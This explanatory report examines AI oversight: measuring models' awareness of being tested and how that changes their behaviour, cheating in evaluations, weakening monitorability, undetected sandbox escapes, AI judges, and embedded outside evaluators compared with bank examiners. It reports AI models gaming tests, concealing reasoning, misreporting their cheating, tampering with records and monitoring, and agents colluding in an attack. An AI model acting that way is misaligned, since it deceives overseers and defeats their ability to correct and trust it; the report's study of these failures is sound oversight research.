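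Issues in Science and Technology's *Escaping AI's Measurement Trap* also makes the Volkswagen comparison, and points out that with AI no human has to design the cheating. Developers reward models for high scores during training, so a habit that raises scores can take hold without anyone intending it. The essay overstates how quickly this happens when it claims that models adapt during a test. A current model normally stays the same throughout a test, and changes when the developer trains it further on similar tasks or when old tests leak into the training data.

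### Measuring whether a model recognises a test

*Evaluation awareness* is an AI model's recognition that it is, or may be, under test. The simplest way to measure it is to count remarks about tests in the model's *chain of thought*, the reasoning that many models write out before they act. The count depends on which remarks the researchers include. *Value Leakage* (2026) counts hedged remarks such as "this might be a test", which stricter rules would exclude.

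This method misses anything the model doesn't write down. Anthropic found significant evaluation awareness in Claude Mythos 5, but the model did not always put it into words. Researchers therefore also look for signs of it in a model's internal computations. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) describes how Anthropic did this for Claude Mythos 5.2. An investigator examined the model's internal states during each test, and a judge scored how much awareness of the test had affected the model's behavior, on a scale from 1 to 10. Mythos 5.2 scored 6 or more in 43% of tests, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. These figures depend on whether the investigator interpreted the internal states correctly.

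Another approach is to ask models directly to tell tests from real use. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) collected 413 records of tests and 333 of real use, and asked 12 models which were which. They scored each model by the chance that it would rate a randomly chosen test as more test-like than a randomly chosen real conversation. Guessing would give 0.5 and perfect discrimination 1. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and the newest model from each commercial developer did better than its predecessors.

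Those scores show what models can do when asked, but a model working on a task may never consider the question. Asking may also suggest the idea to the model, and it may not answer honestly. The choice of conversations affects the scores too. In one of the team's experiments, all the judges rated conversations produced by Claude Opus 4.5 as the most like real use, so a comparison that relied heavily on those conversations could give a misleading ranking.

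*How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, published by the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) on 2 December 2026, warns that several of the properties that make monitoring possible are weakening. A Chinese news report on the study, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), gives many of the figures. In one test, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in a test for misalignment in 96% of runs. Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that evaluators were reading it.

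The 96% is the share of runs in which Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in a test, while Anthropic's 43% is the share of cases in which awareness appeared to influence a choice. The model could also consider that possibility without believing it. If it wondered about tests just as often in its ordinary work, the 96% would show that it was suspicious rather than good at recognising tests.

*Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests* (Chow, June 2026) reported that evaluation awareness in Chinese models had risen from almost none to nearly the American level within a few months.

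### Does awareness change behaviour?

Suppose there is a 10% chance that a model has a serious hidden flaw. A test reveals the flaw 80% of the time if the model does not recognise the test, but only 10% of the time if it does. For simplicity, assume the test never raises a false alarm. If the model never recognises the test, a clean result lowers the chance of a flaw to about 2.2%. If it recognises 96% of tests, the detection rate falls to 12.8% and a clean result lowers the chance only to about 8.8%.

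If recognising a test doesn't change the model's behaviour, the detection rate stays at 80%, however often the model recognises one. An evaluator therefore needs to know both how often the model suspects a test and how much its behaviour changes when it does. cheema's main complaint is that Anthropic's document on Mythos 5.2 gives little or no estimate of the size or direction of this change.

*Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared how six models handled warnings, restrictions and similar obstacles in OpenAI's safety tests and in real use. All six behaved less safely in the tests. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it the test's purpose did. The correct purpose and an incorrect one shifted its results in opposite directions. The gap between tests and real use was largest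 for the models that most often stated a wrong purpose for the test.

peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, found a large effect in a single task that tempted models to take a forbidden shortcut. Claude Fable 5.2 took it in 34% of runs. When the instructions opened with a line stating that the task was part of a benchmark measuring agents' behaviour, this fell to 7%. The same line made little difference to Fable 5.1, which went from 57% to 53%. peralice did the work in a couple of days, chose the line because it had looked the most revealing in an earlier experiment, and calls the findings very tentative.

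The two results may be compatible, because the added line told Fable 5.2 both that it was taking a benchmark and what the benchmark measured. If knowing the purpose is what matters, a company can't correct for evaluation awareness by assuming that models behave worse in real use, because a model may look more dangerous than it is if it misunderstands the test and safer than it is if it understands it.

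Improvement from one model to the next is also hard to interpret. After a Claude model misbehaved badly during one of UK AISI's tests, newer models did better in similar situations. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Anthropic and UK AISI disagree about whether the improvement came from better training or from the newer models recognising the tests. Better scores alone can't settle the question, since either cause would produce them.

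None of this shows that a model which recognises a test is deceiving anyone. To show deception, a researcher would need evidence that the model changed its behaviour to create a false impression. The fall from 34% to 7% is consistent with that, but also with a model that took the line as a hint about what the user wanted. Under Anthropic's published principles for Claude, quoted in cheema, the model may mention that it suspects a test but should behave as if the consequences may be real. A model that writes down its suspicion is more open with its evaluators than one that keeps quiet.

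### Mistaking real people for part of a test

A model can also mistake a real situation for a test. In July 2026, during a cybersecurity evaluation by UK AISI, Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who were not involved in the exercise. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the situation in simulation to find out why. The model often reasoned that its targets were simulated, but its justifications were invalid. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. The team found similar results in other developers' models.

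A model's belief that it was being tested is therefore a poor excuse for bad behaviour. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that evaluators treat such behaviour as important evidence even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation. Otherwise a company could dismiss every bad result as play-acting while accepting every good one as sincere.

In its incident that month, OpenAI made a different mistake as overseer. It believed that the agents it was testing were isolated, but METR's investigation later found that about 1,200 of them had been in contact with one another and that hundreds had joined the attack on Hugging Face. METR thought the agents' main motive was probably to learn how the test was scored. According to a letter from the office of US Representative Casar, OpenAI then quarantined the model at the centre of the incident and held back its largest planned training run while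 it checked its safeguards.

Anthropic had also tested its models before they broke into real computer systems. The problem already existed when Anthropic ran its pre-release checks, but the company later acknowledged that those checks had not warned it of misalignment this severe.

### What UK AISI expects to weaken

UK AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* summarises a study, published in May 2026, of how people oversee AI models and how long current methods will last. The study drew on earlier research, the institute's own analysis and interviews with 25 experts at AI companies, governments, charities and universities. It found more than twenty ways in which oversight could get worse. Most current methods depend on features of today's models that future models may lack.

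| Method | What it depends on | Why it may weaken or prove insufficient |
|---|---|---|
| Reading the model's chain of thought | Models reason in text that people can read | Further training may make the text less informative, and new designs may do the reasoning internally |
| Watching only what the model does | Harmful actions are easy to recognise | Some harmful actions look like ordinary work |
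| Testing before release | Models have a limited ability to recognise tests and adapt to them | Models are getting better at both |
| Reading models' memories and their messages to one another | Models store and exchange information as text | They may switch to formats that people can't read |

The obvious replacements aren't ready. Taylor (2026) explains in *Loss of Oversight* that companies have begun using simple tools to examine a model's internal computations, but more advanced tools aren't mature enough for wide use where safety depends on them. Developers can also train models to admit what they have done, though a model that learns to confess in training may not do so once deployed.

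The experts disagreed about some of the most important points, including whether designs that reason internally will become dominant, how much can be learned from *honeypots* (staged opportunities to misbehave), and whether watching a model's actions and blocking suspicious ones would be enough to prevent harm. The study's forecasts depend on judgements like these, so they are weaker evidence than measurements.

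The December results provide some of those measurements. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) tracked the properties that monitoring depends on and found many of them weakening, some faster than they had expected.

One experiment measured how much a model can work out without writing anything down. 凤凰网科技 reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved maths problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, while the best earlier model in the study managed only problems that would take about six. Such a model could plan more of a harmful action without leaving a written trace. Newer models were also better at leaving specified topics out of their reasoning when researchers told them to. The experiment did not measure how often they do this in ordinary use.

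In another experiment, the researchers asked models to break out of a simulated *sandbox*, a closed environment that limits what a program can reach. A monitor watched the models' actions but could not read their reasoning. In the weakest sandbox, Mythos 5.2 escaped without raising an alarm in 45% of the attempts it carried out, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. The 45% excludes runs in which the model refused to take part. Mythos 5.2 refused in 64% of all its runs, even though this version had its safeguards turned off. If it refused equally often in the weakest sandbox, about 16% of runs there ended in an undetected escape. Because the researchers had asked for the escapes, the experiment measured the model's ability to escape undetected rather than its tendency to try.

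### Cheating in tests

UK AISI has also looked for unprompted misbehaviour. Its *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* defines cheating as reaching a goal by an action outside the task's scope or against its rules. The institute studied its cybersecurity tests, in which a model has to find text hidden in a simulated computer system. Every model it checked sometimes tried to cheat.

The institute's use of the word "cheating" does not necessarily imply an intention to deceive, and some models may have misunderstood the rules. When models from different developers were compared, the more capable ones did not cheat more often, which suggests that a developer's training methods matter as well as a model's ability. Cheating and hiding an ability both make test results unreliable, but cheating usually makes a model look more capable than it is, while hiding an ability makes it look less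 capable.

Asking the models was not a reliable way to find out whether they had cheated, because they did not consistently admit it. They described what they had done as wrong less than half the time. Reading their written reasoning often did not help either, because many models did not mention the cheating there. In some cases, a model considered whether an action would be cheating and then went ahead.

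*Monitorability Disposition in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) gave models a way to report their own misbehaviour to an AI or human monitor. The models did so in about 16% of the cases that warranted it and never in the most serious ones. Stronger instructions to use the reporting tools produced more reports, but still none of serious misbehaviour, so an overseer who relied on these reports would learn mostly about minor misbehaviour.

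UK AISI uses another AI model to search for cheating, and its staff read the records by hand before publishing any results about a model's abilities. To the best of its knowledge, no model has cheated undetected in those published results. The institute estimated how much cheating its AI monitor misses by testing it on examples that people had already found. This test measures how often the monitor detects the kinds of cheating people notice, but not how much cheating both people and the monitor miss.

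### Models still leave many traces

The same research contains considerable evidence that overseers can still catch models. The May study concluded that existing methods largely work well on today's systems, and Taylor personally thought that people currently have "pretty decent oversight". In the December experiments, the monitor caught nearly all the escapes that required the most complicated actions. Models also struggled to keep a topic out of their reasoning when that reasoning ran to tens of thousands of words. UK AISI therefore still considers monitoring useful, especially where misbehaviour is hard to hide or needs long reasoning.

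Models that misbehave often don't try to hide it, or hide it clumsily. OpenAI found that its agents had tried to alter records of their own work and to weaken the monitoring of some internal tasks, but had been open about this in their written reasoning. METR found no evidence that any of the agents had successfully tampered with that reasoning. In one UK AISI test that was impossible to solve because of a mistake, a model kept trying to cheat until it set off a security alert, though it did no damage.

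To behave well only in tests, a model also has to recognise them reliably. The best score in Li and colleagues' study was 0.89, so even that model would sometimes mistake a test for real use and reveal how it behaves outside tests.

These failures to hide are reassuring about careless or easily confused models, but less so about a model that hides well, because overseers can count only the attempts they discover. Monitors also depend partly on models behaving naturally while watched. When OpenAI told its agents that a monitor was present, they wrote down much less of their reasoning.

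### When AI helps to check AI

An AI system can also affect its own oversight, apart from evaluation awareness, when people give it some of the oversight work. UK AISI describes it as typical practice to use one advanced AI agent to monitor another, because agents produce far more text than people can read. The Next Web reports that Claude writes a large majority of the code that goes into Anthropic's main software. If that code includes tests or monitoring tools, Claude could hide a problem with itself just by making a mistake.

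Anthropic's searches for break-ins by its own models show the benefits and risks of using AI to check AI. The first search relied on an AI agent and missed the fourth incident. In the second, a simple filter picked out 9.2 million records for Claude to review, far more than a human team could have read in a reasonable time. The second search's result was reassuring, but it depends on Claude having recognised misconduct by other Claude models.

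AI judges may favour work that resembles their own. Li and colleagues measured a related bias when they asked models to rate conversations from 0 (real use) to 1 (a test). On average, models rated conversations produced by their own family 0.498 and those from other families 0.521. This difference is small, and the task was to recognise tests, so the result doesn't show whether the same models would fairly grade the quality or honesty of each other's work.

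An AI judge that doesn't favour the model it checks can still share that model's blind spots. In Kohli's experiment, nine AI judges made so many of the same mistakes that they were only about as useful as two independent ones. A company that has one Claude model check another may therefore gain less than it would from a judge that makes different mistakes, such as a person or a simple program that looks for forbidden actions.

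People aren't always better judges than automatic graders, though. When peralice's graders marked some of Fable 5.2's solutions as cheating, peralice skimmed the records and at first thought the graders were wrong, because the model's explanations sounded honest. Comparing the explanations with the code showed that the graders were right. Fable 5.2 had said its solutions used slightly different numbers from the ones in the code, and the difference mattered.

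Anthropic went furthest in having a model check its maker when it asked Mythos 5 to review the August 2026 risk report. The review began with a disclosure of the model's conflict of interest. The Next Web's account of the review includes two facts that a company might have preferred to leave out: senior staff had disagreed about whether to raise the risk rating, and a mechanism for keeping certain data out of training had failed repeatedly, with some tests leaking into the training data. A model trained on a test may recognise it later, so this leak weakens the tests that the risk report relies on.

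Anthropic listed as a limitation of its argument that evaluation awareness might be more common than it believed. The review gave readers more information about this weakness than an outsider could have found from the finished report alone. But Anthropic chose the question the review would address and decided how to respond to its findings. It said the first two criticisms would have been worth addressing in more detail if it had had more time, and it published the report without doing so.

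## Does placing evaluators inside the company help?

METR's reviewers had only Anthropic's own report as evidence when they judged the risk from misalignment in its models. Anthropic and OpenAI have since begun to let outside evaluators work in their offices. An *embedded evaluator* is one whose staff work inside the company with access close to an employee's.

Apollo Research tests whether AI models secretly work against their developers. Its *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives the main reason for placing evaluators inside the company, which is that evaluators who first see a finished model are too late to catch some problems. Outsiders have usually examined a model shortly before release, but the behaviour behind the attack on Hugging Face arose much earlier in development. A misaligned model could also do harm while only the company's staff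 are using it, for example by tampering with its successor.

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised evaluators ongoing, "employee-like" access and cited a precedent in banking, where government supervisors sometimes work alongside a bank's staff. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, made a similar promise that month.

### What Anthropic and OpenAI allow

Anthropic chose METR, and announced on 15 October that METR's access had begun (*An update on independent evaluators*, 2026). According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), six METR employees have desks and equipment at Anthropic and can use internal tools much as its own risk assessment teams do. METR may publish its findings, and Anthropic cannot veto them. But Anthropic can require redactions within categories of sensitive information it defined in advance,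 and it decides whether a passage falls into one. Anthropic's other evaluators, including the consultancy Accenture, get less access and narrower rights to publish.

OpenAI announced agreements with four evaluators on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. They are METR, Apollo, the nonprofit research laboratory Transluce, and Goodfire, a company that studies models' internal computations. OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask the evaluators to delay publication.

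| Evaluator | Team or timing | What it examines | Further limits on what readers learn |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Six people, ongoing | Anthropic's risks, using internal tools | Anthropic decides what fits the redaction categories |
| Apollo at OpenAI | Six people for four months | Whether models try to subvert safeguards, and whether anyone would notice | Apollo can't publish what staff say unless OpenAI confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently |
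| METR at OpenAI | Two assessments | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest training run of one kind, and later its monitoring | The first assessment covers only that run |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks from early December | Selected tests of models' alignment | Transluce can't publish results on models that OpenAI uses only internally |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | Embedded researchers | Models' internal computations during training | The findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

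Payment is less of a problem here than it was in Gujarat. METR takes no money from any AI company, and Transluce takes none from OpenAI, although OpenAI pays for the computing, equipment and workspace. But the companies choose their evaluators, and OpenAI must approve each Transluce employee who takes part. No law requires the companies to let an evaluator stay or return.

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes what happens when Transluce and OpenAI disagree. Transluce can ask for more access, and OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce will publish what it requested and what OpenAI refused, and it can appeal to OpenAI's executives and to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. That committee, which has authority over the company, will also receive the unredacted report, so it will know what Transluce found in the internal models even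 though the public won't.

The rule about conversations could keep important information from readers. Suppose an engineer tells an Apollo researcher that a monitor was switched off for a weekend. Apollo can publish this only if it finds the gap in the logs or OpenAI formally confirms it. If OpenAI declines, Apollo can tell readers so and explain how this limits its conclusions. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls such permissions "meta-transparency" rights. They make it harder to hide that something is missing, but readers still wouldn't learn that the monitor was off.

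The engineer may never get to speak to Apollo. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with an employee who approaches its team without prior approval. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, objected that only two of the four evaluators seemed free to talk to staff and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that evaluators can ask to speak to more people, that no standards yet exist for this kind of work, and that it expects to deepen the relationships.

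Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of evaluators but thinks the terms fall short of Altman's promise and that Goodfire's role looks like ordinary contract work. Transluce writes that its access is not comparable to "employee-level" or "employee-like" access. OpenAI has a fair reason for some caution, because thieves could target any outsider who holds its secrets. METR reported two security incidents of its own in 2026, including the theft of a key for using public models, though it believes the attackers reached nothing sensitive. The risk of theft is a reason to keep evaluators on company equipment, but hardly to stop them from talking to engineers.

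### What METR found out at Anthropic

On 5 November METR published an assessment of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. The work began in August, two months before Anthropic announced the embedding arrangement. Anthropic could redact any non-public information, a broader right than the one it announced in October. The assessment therefore shows what close access can achieve, but doesn't fully test the new terms.

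According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic gave METR benchmark scores for unreleased models, internal measurements from training, and time with researchers who could explain them. METR did not ask to try the unreleased models. It also learned when each model had become available to most of Anthropic's employees. An outsider who has only public release dates can't tell how quickly a company's models are improving if the best ones stay inside for months.

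Most of the METR team concluded that, on well-specified tasks, Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast in October 2026 as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were as low as 1.3 times as fast or as high as 3. Its main analysis of benchmark scores gave 1.9, but other reasonable assumptions about the difficulty of the tests gave results from 1.1 to 2.9.

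METR also tried to explain the increase. It ruled out faster growth in computing power. One researcher thought hiring was probably the biggest factor, while another described trying far more ideas now that AI could implement them. METR subjectively estimated that AI accounted for roughly 80% of the increase by October. In informal polls, staff said on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their work. METR gave this little weight. An employee who sets up ten experiments in a day may still have to wait a week for the computers to run them.

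Access made the biggest difference to METR's reading of Anthropic's claims. The company's public report in August described the speed-up from AI as significant but smaller than a factor of 2. In the confidential version, its central estimate was just under 2, and it considered a higher figure plausible. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's leading indicators. Someone who read only the public statement could reasonably have imagined 1.3. The statement was honest about the central estimate, but it made the company look further from a factor of 2 than its own figures suggested.

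In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published the same day, METR agreed that the catastrophic risks from the models Anthropic had in mid-July were low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed an early warning threshold.

Shorter visits have found more concrete problems. METR's *Updates* lists two exercises in which outsiders attacked a company's systems for monitoring its own AI agents. One METR employee spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's systems in early 2026 and found several new vulnerabilities. A METR employee and a colleague from the research group Redwood Research later spent three weeks attacking OpenAI's and also found new vulnerabilities. A reviewer who read only the companies' descriptions of their monitoring would probably have missed these weaknesses, because the companies did not know about them.

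Readers of the November assessment learned far less than METR did. METR could share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the supporting evidence that METR had found most informative. METR listed the important evidence it could and could not discuss. It also warned that much of the redacted material had several plausible interpretations, which is when readers would most want to see the evidence themselves. Another expert might have reached a different figure from the same evidence, such as 1.3 or 3. METR acknowledged that readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

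A sceptical reader also cannot safely treat the missing parts as bad news. Anthropic said it was protecting details that could help other AI developers speed up, and that reason would apply whether the news was good or bad.

### How resident examiners have done at banks

Anthropic has compared its embedded evaluators to the government examiners who work inside large American banks. The history of those examiners gives some idea of how working closely with a company affects an overseer over many years.

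After the 2008 financial crisis, the Federal Reserve Bank of New York asked David Beim, a finance professor at Columbia University, to examine how it had supervised banks. In *Report on Systemic Risk and Bank Supervision* (2009), Beim found examiners who deferred to the banks and feared contradicting their own managers, who watered down findings until everybody could agree on them. One person told Beim's team that capture had set in within three weeks of starting the job. Beim recommended hiring experts willing to speak up and encouraging them to do so.

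Carmen Segarra, a lawyer, joined the New York Fed in 2011 and worked inside Goldman Sachs. She secretly recorded about 46 hours of conversations, and in 2014 the news organisation ProPublica and the radio programme This American Life published extracts. In one, examiners discussed a deal that a senior colleague considered legal but shady. One examiner worried that Goldman might stop volunteering such information if they sounded critical, even though they had a legal right to it. METR has no such right, so its reluctance to contest redactions is easier to understand.

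Segarra also concluded that Goldman lacked an adequate company-wide policy on conflicts of interest. By her account, her managers pressed her to change this finding and fired her when she refused. The New York Fed denied her account, and a court dismissed her lawsuit without a trial. The extracts cover one team and journalists selected them, but they fit what Beim had heard from other staff two years before Segarra arrived.

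Deference was only part of the problem at Silicon Valley Bank, which collapsed in March 2023 after customers tried to withdraw their money all at once. That April, Michael Barr, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, published a review of how the Fed had supervised the bank. The bank had roughly tripled in size in two years, and supervisors were slow to see how vulnerable it had become. But when it failed, it had 31 unresolved warnings from them, about three times the average for similar banks. The supervisors had the power to make the bank change but did not use it early or forcefully enough.

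These are failures that someone chose to investigate, and supervision looks better in ordinary years. *The Impact of Supervision on Bank Performance* (Hirtle, Kovner and Plosser, 2020) uses records of how supervisors spend their time. The largest banks in each Federal Reserve district get more attention than banks of similar size and risk in other districts. Those banks made less risky loans and had steadier results, without growing more slowly or earning less. The researchers had ties to the New York Fed, but their result is hard to reconcile with the idea that examiners achieve nothing.

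Rotating examiners is a common remedy when they grow too close to a bank. *Inconsistent Regulators* (Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues, 2014) studied a similar arrangement. American law makes federal and state supervisors take turns examining many banks on a fixed schedule, so the same bank gets ratings from both. Federal supervisors downgraded banks almost twice as often as state supervisors did. More banks failed where state supervisors were more lenient than federal ones. The study found no evidence that state supervisors were hoping for jobs at the banks, and attributed their leniency partly to concern for the local economy.

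The study compared agencies, so it doesn't show that replacing one examiner with a colleague from the same office would help. For AI companies, it suggests that sending Apollo into Anthropic after METR may achieve more than swapping METR's six people for six others from METR, because a new organisation has different habits and managers.

Bank examiners also have legal powers that METR lacks. A bank can't refuse them entry or send them away, and obstructing an examination is a crime. Regulators can order a bank to stop a dangerous practice and can remove its executives. Since 2005, the law has required senior examiners to wait a year before working for a bank they recently examined. OpenAI's agreements also include cooling-off periods, but these are set by contract.

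Bank examiners' reports and ratings, however, are secret by law. Examiners can do without publicity because the regulator can give orders. METR can't order Anthropic to do anything. Apart from persuading the company's staff, its influence comes from what it can tell the public, so a redaction takes away much of its power.

### Is METR independent enough?

SE Gyges argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (2026) that it is not. Gyges wrote the essay in September, a month before Anthropic announced its terms, and thinks the comparison with bank supervisors is so misleading that it amounts to an attempt to sabotage real oversight. The essay offers no direct evidence of that motive, and its points about METR's position deserve more attention than this accusation.

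METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of those employees. Gyges argues that an accountant with such ties would have to withdraw from an audit. Kwak's account of cultural capture implies that friendship has the most influence when evidence is ambiguous, and METR describes much of its November evidence as open to interpretation. But METR's conclusions in October and November were less reassuring than Anthropic's. Evaluators who deferred to their friends would not have written them, though nobody knows whether evaluators without these ties would have been harsher.

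METR's policy is to reduce conflicts of interest where it can and disclose the rest in its reports. Gyges wants an accounting firm to review METR's conflicts publicly. METR could arrange this without Anthropic's permission, and readers would no longer have to trust METR's own description of its conflicts.

The argument about money is more mixed. METR refuses cash from AI companies but accepts large amounts of free access to their models, which Gyges values at millions of dollars. An evaluator has to run a model to test it, so charging for that would make little sense. But METR also uses the free access for its own research and engineering, and a company that withdrew it would set back that work.

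Gyges also traces $10 million of METR's funding to a programme at the RAND Corporation, a research institute. That programme was funded by Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic organisation whose main funders have invested in Anthropic. Gyges suspects that everyone expected the money to reach METR but admits to having no proof. METR can't accept donations from employees of leading AI companies or at their direction, but this rule would not exclude an investor. Still, $10 million would be about a seventh of the roughly $71 million in commitments that METR reported raising in the six months to August 2026, so losing one such donor would hurt METR but not close it.

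METR told journalists that it had about 35 employees, while Anthropic has thousands. Gyges concludes that METR could not even record what Anthropic is doing. That is true, but an overseer can be useful without watching everything. One person found holes in Anthropic's monitoring in three weeks. Six people who choose well where to look may find serious problems, as long as Anthropic can't predict their choices, but they could not honestly vouch for the whole company.

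The hardest objection to answer is that Anthropic can end the arrangement at any time, and METR's employees know this. Gyges thinks Anthropic could at least have signed a contract giving a real auditor enforceable powers. A law would be stronger than a contract because it would also bind companies that hadn't volunteered. Anthropic has promised to propose by 15 December 2026 how governments could support embedded evaluators, including their funding, access and independence.

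### Verdicts and evidence

Even an evaluator that nobody could dismiss might be wrong. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Ajeya Cotra (2026) argues that evaluators should therefore publish as much of their evidence as possible along with their conclusions. Cotra, who works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity, thinks readers will generally have to trust that evaluators aren't lying, but should not have to trust their judgement on difficult scientific questions.

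Cotra expects three benefits. AI companies would learn how their rivals handle safety in enough detail to copy what works, which competitors would find awkward to arrange in private. Scientists outside the industry, who have less to gain from moving fast, could join the discussion. Readers could also tell careful evaluators from friendly ones, so a company would benefit less from inviting a friendly one.

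Cotra also thinks that talk of "verifying" companies' safety claims is premature, because most of the claims are too vague to prove or disprove. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) instead builds its evaluations around checking specific claims. The two approaches may differ less than they seem to. One claim Apollo will check at OpenAI is that models have not attempted subversion during internal use, and a single clear attempt would refute it. Another, that monitors could detect the reasoning behind such an attempt, is much harder to settle, and Cotra's open-ended gathering of evidence would suit it better.

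Publishing evidence also makes it easier for others to repeat the work. EconoTimes reports that Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, said in October that results are hard to compare when evaluators use inconsistent methods. She also said that repeating a test may require access to a model's weights, the numbers produced by training that determine how the model behaves.

Six weeks after Cotra's essay, METR published its heavily redacted assessment of Anthropic. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who oversees its safety policy, agreed that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other laboratories how to go faster. His argument has some merit here, because a full explanation of why Anthropic's research sped up would partly show others how to speed up theirs, and Cotra is among those who worry about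 the pace. The argument is weaker for evidence about misbehaving models or faulty monitors, which rivals could use mainly to make their own systems safer.

Publishing the details a year later would make them less useful to competitors, but also to anyone deciding what to do now. Brinsa points out that when AI helps to build its successor, oversight has to happen after the company makes an advance and before it discloses it. If the public can't see the evidence in time, someone with the power to act on it needs to see it. Transluce's full report will go to a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, but no government office is due to receive it.

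## Can weak oversight be worse than none?

Gyges's complaint that METR's role at Anthropic undermines real oversight is a version of an older, more general argument. Weak oversight can make people more confident, which leads them to put more at stake. It does net harm when this raises their expected losses by more than its checks reduce them.

Suppose 100 families live beside a plant with a 10% chance of a serious hidden problem. The inspector who detects only one problem in ten sends a clean letter, which lowers the chance to 9.5% by the earlier Bayes' rule calculation. Reassured by the letter, another 100 families move in, and the expected number of families harmed rises from 10 to 19. Any growth in the number of families above about 5% would have increased expected harm. A clean letter from the inspector with the 80% detection rate lowers the chance to 2.3%, so the number of families could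 more than quadruple before expected harm rose.

This calculation covers only plants with a clean letter. Across 1,000 plants, the weak inspector also finds 10 of the 100 problems. If the owners fix those and exposure doubles at the other plants, total harm is 1.8 times what it would be without her.

People usually get something in return for greater exposure, so it isn't always a mistake. Say a family saves £5,000 by living near the plant and would lose £100,000 if the boiler burst. At a 2.3% risk the expected loss is £2,300, so moving there makes sense, but at 9.5% the expected loss is £9,500. A family that mistakes the weak inspector for the good one expects to gain £2,700 but loses £4,500 on average.

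To find out whether a real overseer does more harm than good, a researcher would need to know what share of wrongdoing it catches, how much more people risk because of its clean reports, how much, if at all, the fear of being caught improves conduct, and which other precautions people drop because they rely on it. The last three require a comparison with similar places that have no overseer. Nobody knows, for example, how much less Madoff's clients would have invested if the SEC had never examined his firm.

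### When a check becomes a permit or a shield

*The Audit Society* (Power, 1999), first published in 1997, is the best-known account of how audits can reassure people without protecting them. In it, the accounting scholar Michael Power argues that politicians demanded more accountability than auditors could deliver. Auditors increasingly examined organisations' own control systems, which leave records, and organisations changed their work to make it easier to audit. For example, a plant might hire a clerk to improve its log when it needed a fitter to repair a valve. The book doesn't measure how much extra risk people took because they were reassured.

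Research on American courts gives more direct evidence of reliance. The Civil Rights Act of 1964 banned discrimination at work in very general terms, so employers worked out for themselves how to comply. They wrote policies, opened equal opportunity offices and set up grievance procedures. In *When organizations rule*, Edelman, Krieger and colleagues describe how these measures came to symbolise compliance, first within organisations and eventually for judges, who began to accept them as evidence that an employer had not discriminated.

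In *When “Best Practices” Win, Employees Lose*, Krieger, Best and Edelman (2015) examined whether employers won more often when a judge treated a policy or procedure as evidence of fair treatment without seriously asking whether it worked. Trained law students identified such cases in a random sample of 1,024 federal court opinions from 1965 to 1999. Employers were much more likely to win outright in those cases, even after controlling for the type of claim, the court and the year. The pattern was strongest among liberal judges, who otherwise tended to favour employees.

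In a case from 2000, an employee said her supervisor had harassed her. Under her employer's policy, she was supposed to complain first to her immediate supervisor, the person she was accusing, and the policy included no promise to protect her from retaliation. The court acknowledged these flaws but still counted the policy in the employer's favour, because "any reasonable policy will do".

The study can't prove that the policies changed the verdicts, because a judge who already believed the employer might have cited its grievance procedure to support a decision made on other grounds. But the opinions show judges accepting measures that could not have worked.

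*The Sorry State of Civil Rights*, Dobbin's review of Edelman's book, also describes effects outside the courtroom. Psychologists have found that announcing a diversity seminar can make workers less likely to notice discrimination, and employees' own lawyers advise them to drop cases when the employer has such programmes. An empty policy can therefore weaken a lawsuit that might have exposed the problem. In the boiler town, this would be like the inspector's letter stopping families from suing after an explosion.

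*Political Economy and Working Law* (2019), a critique of Edelman, argues that managers' versions of compliance are not always harmful. Krieger and colleagues themselves cite research in which agreements that held employers accountable for specific goals and timetables increased the number of women and minorities in management, while diversity training and networking programmes achieved little.

Financial regulators went further than the courts by writing private agencies' credit ratings into their rules. From 2002, American banks needed at least $4 of capital, their own money to absorb losses, for every $100 of ordinary home mortgages they held. If a financial firm bundled similar mortgages into securities and a rating agency gave those one of its top two grades, a bank needed only $1.60 per $100. With $8 million of capital, a bank could hold $200 million of mortgages or $500 million of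 highly rated securities, whether or not anyone there believed the ratings.

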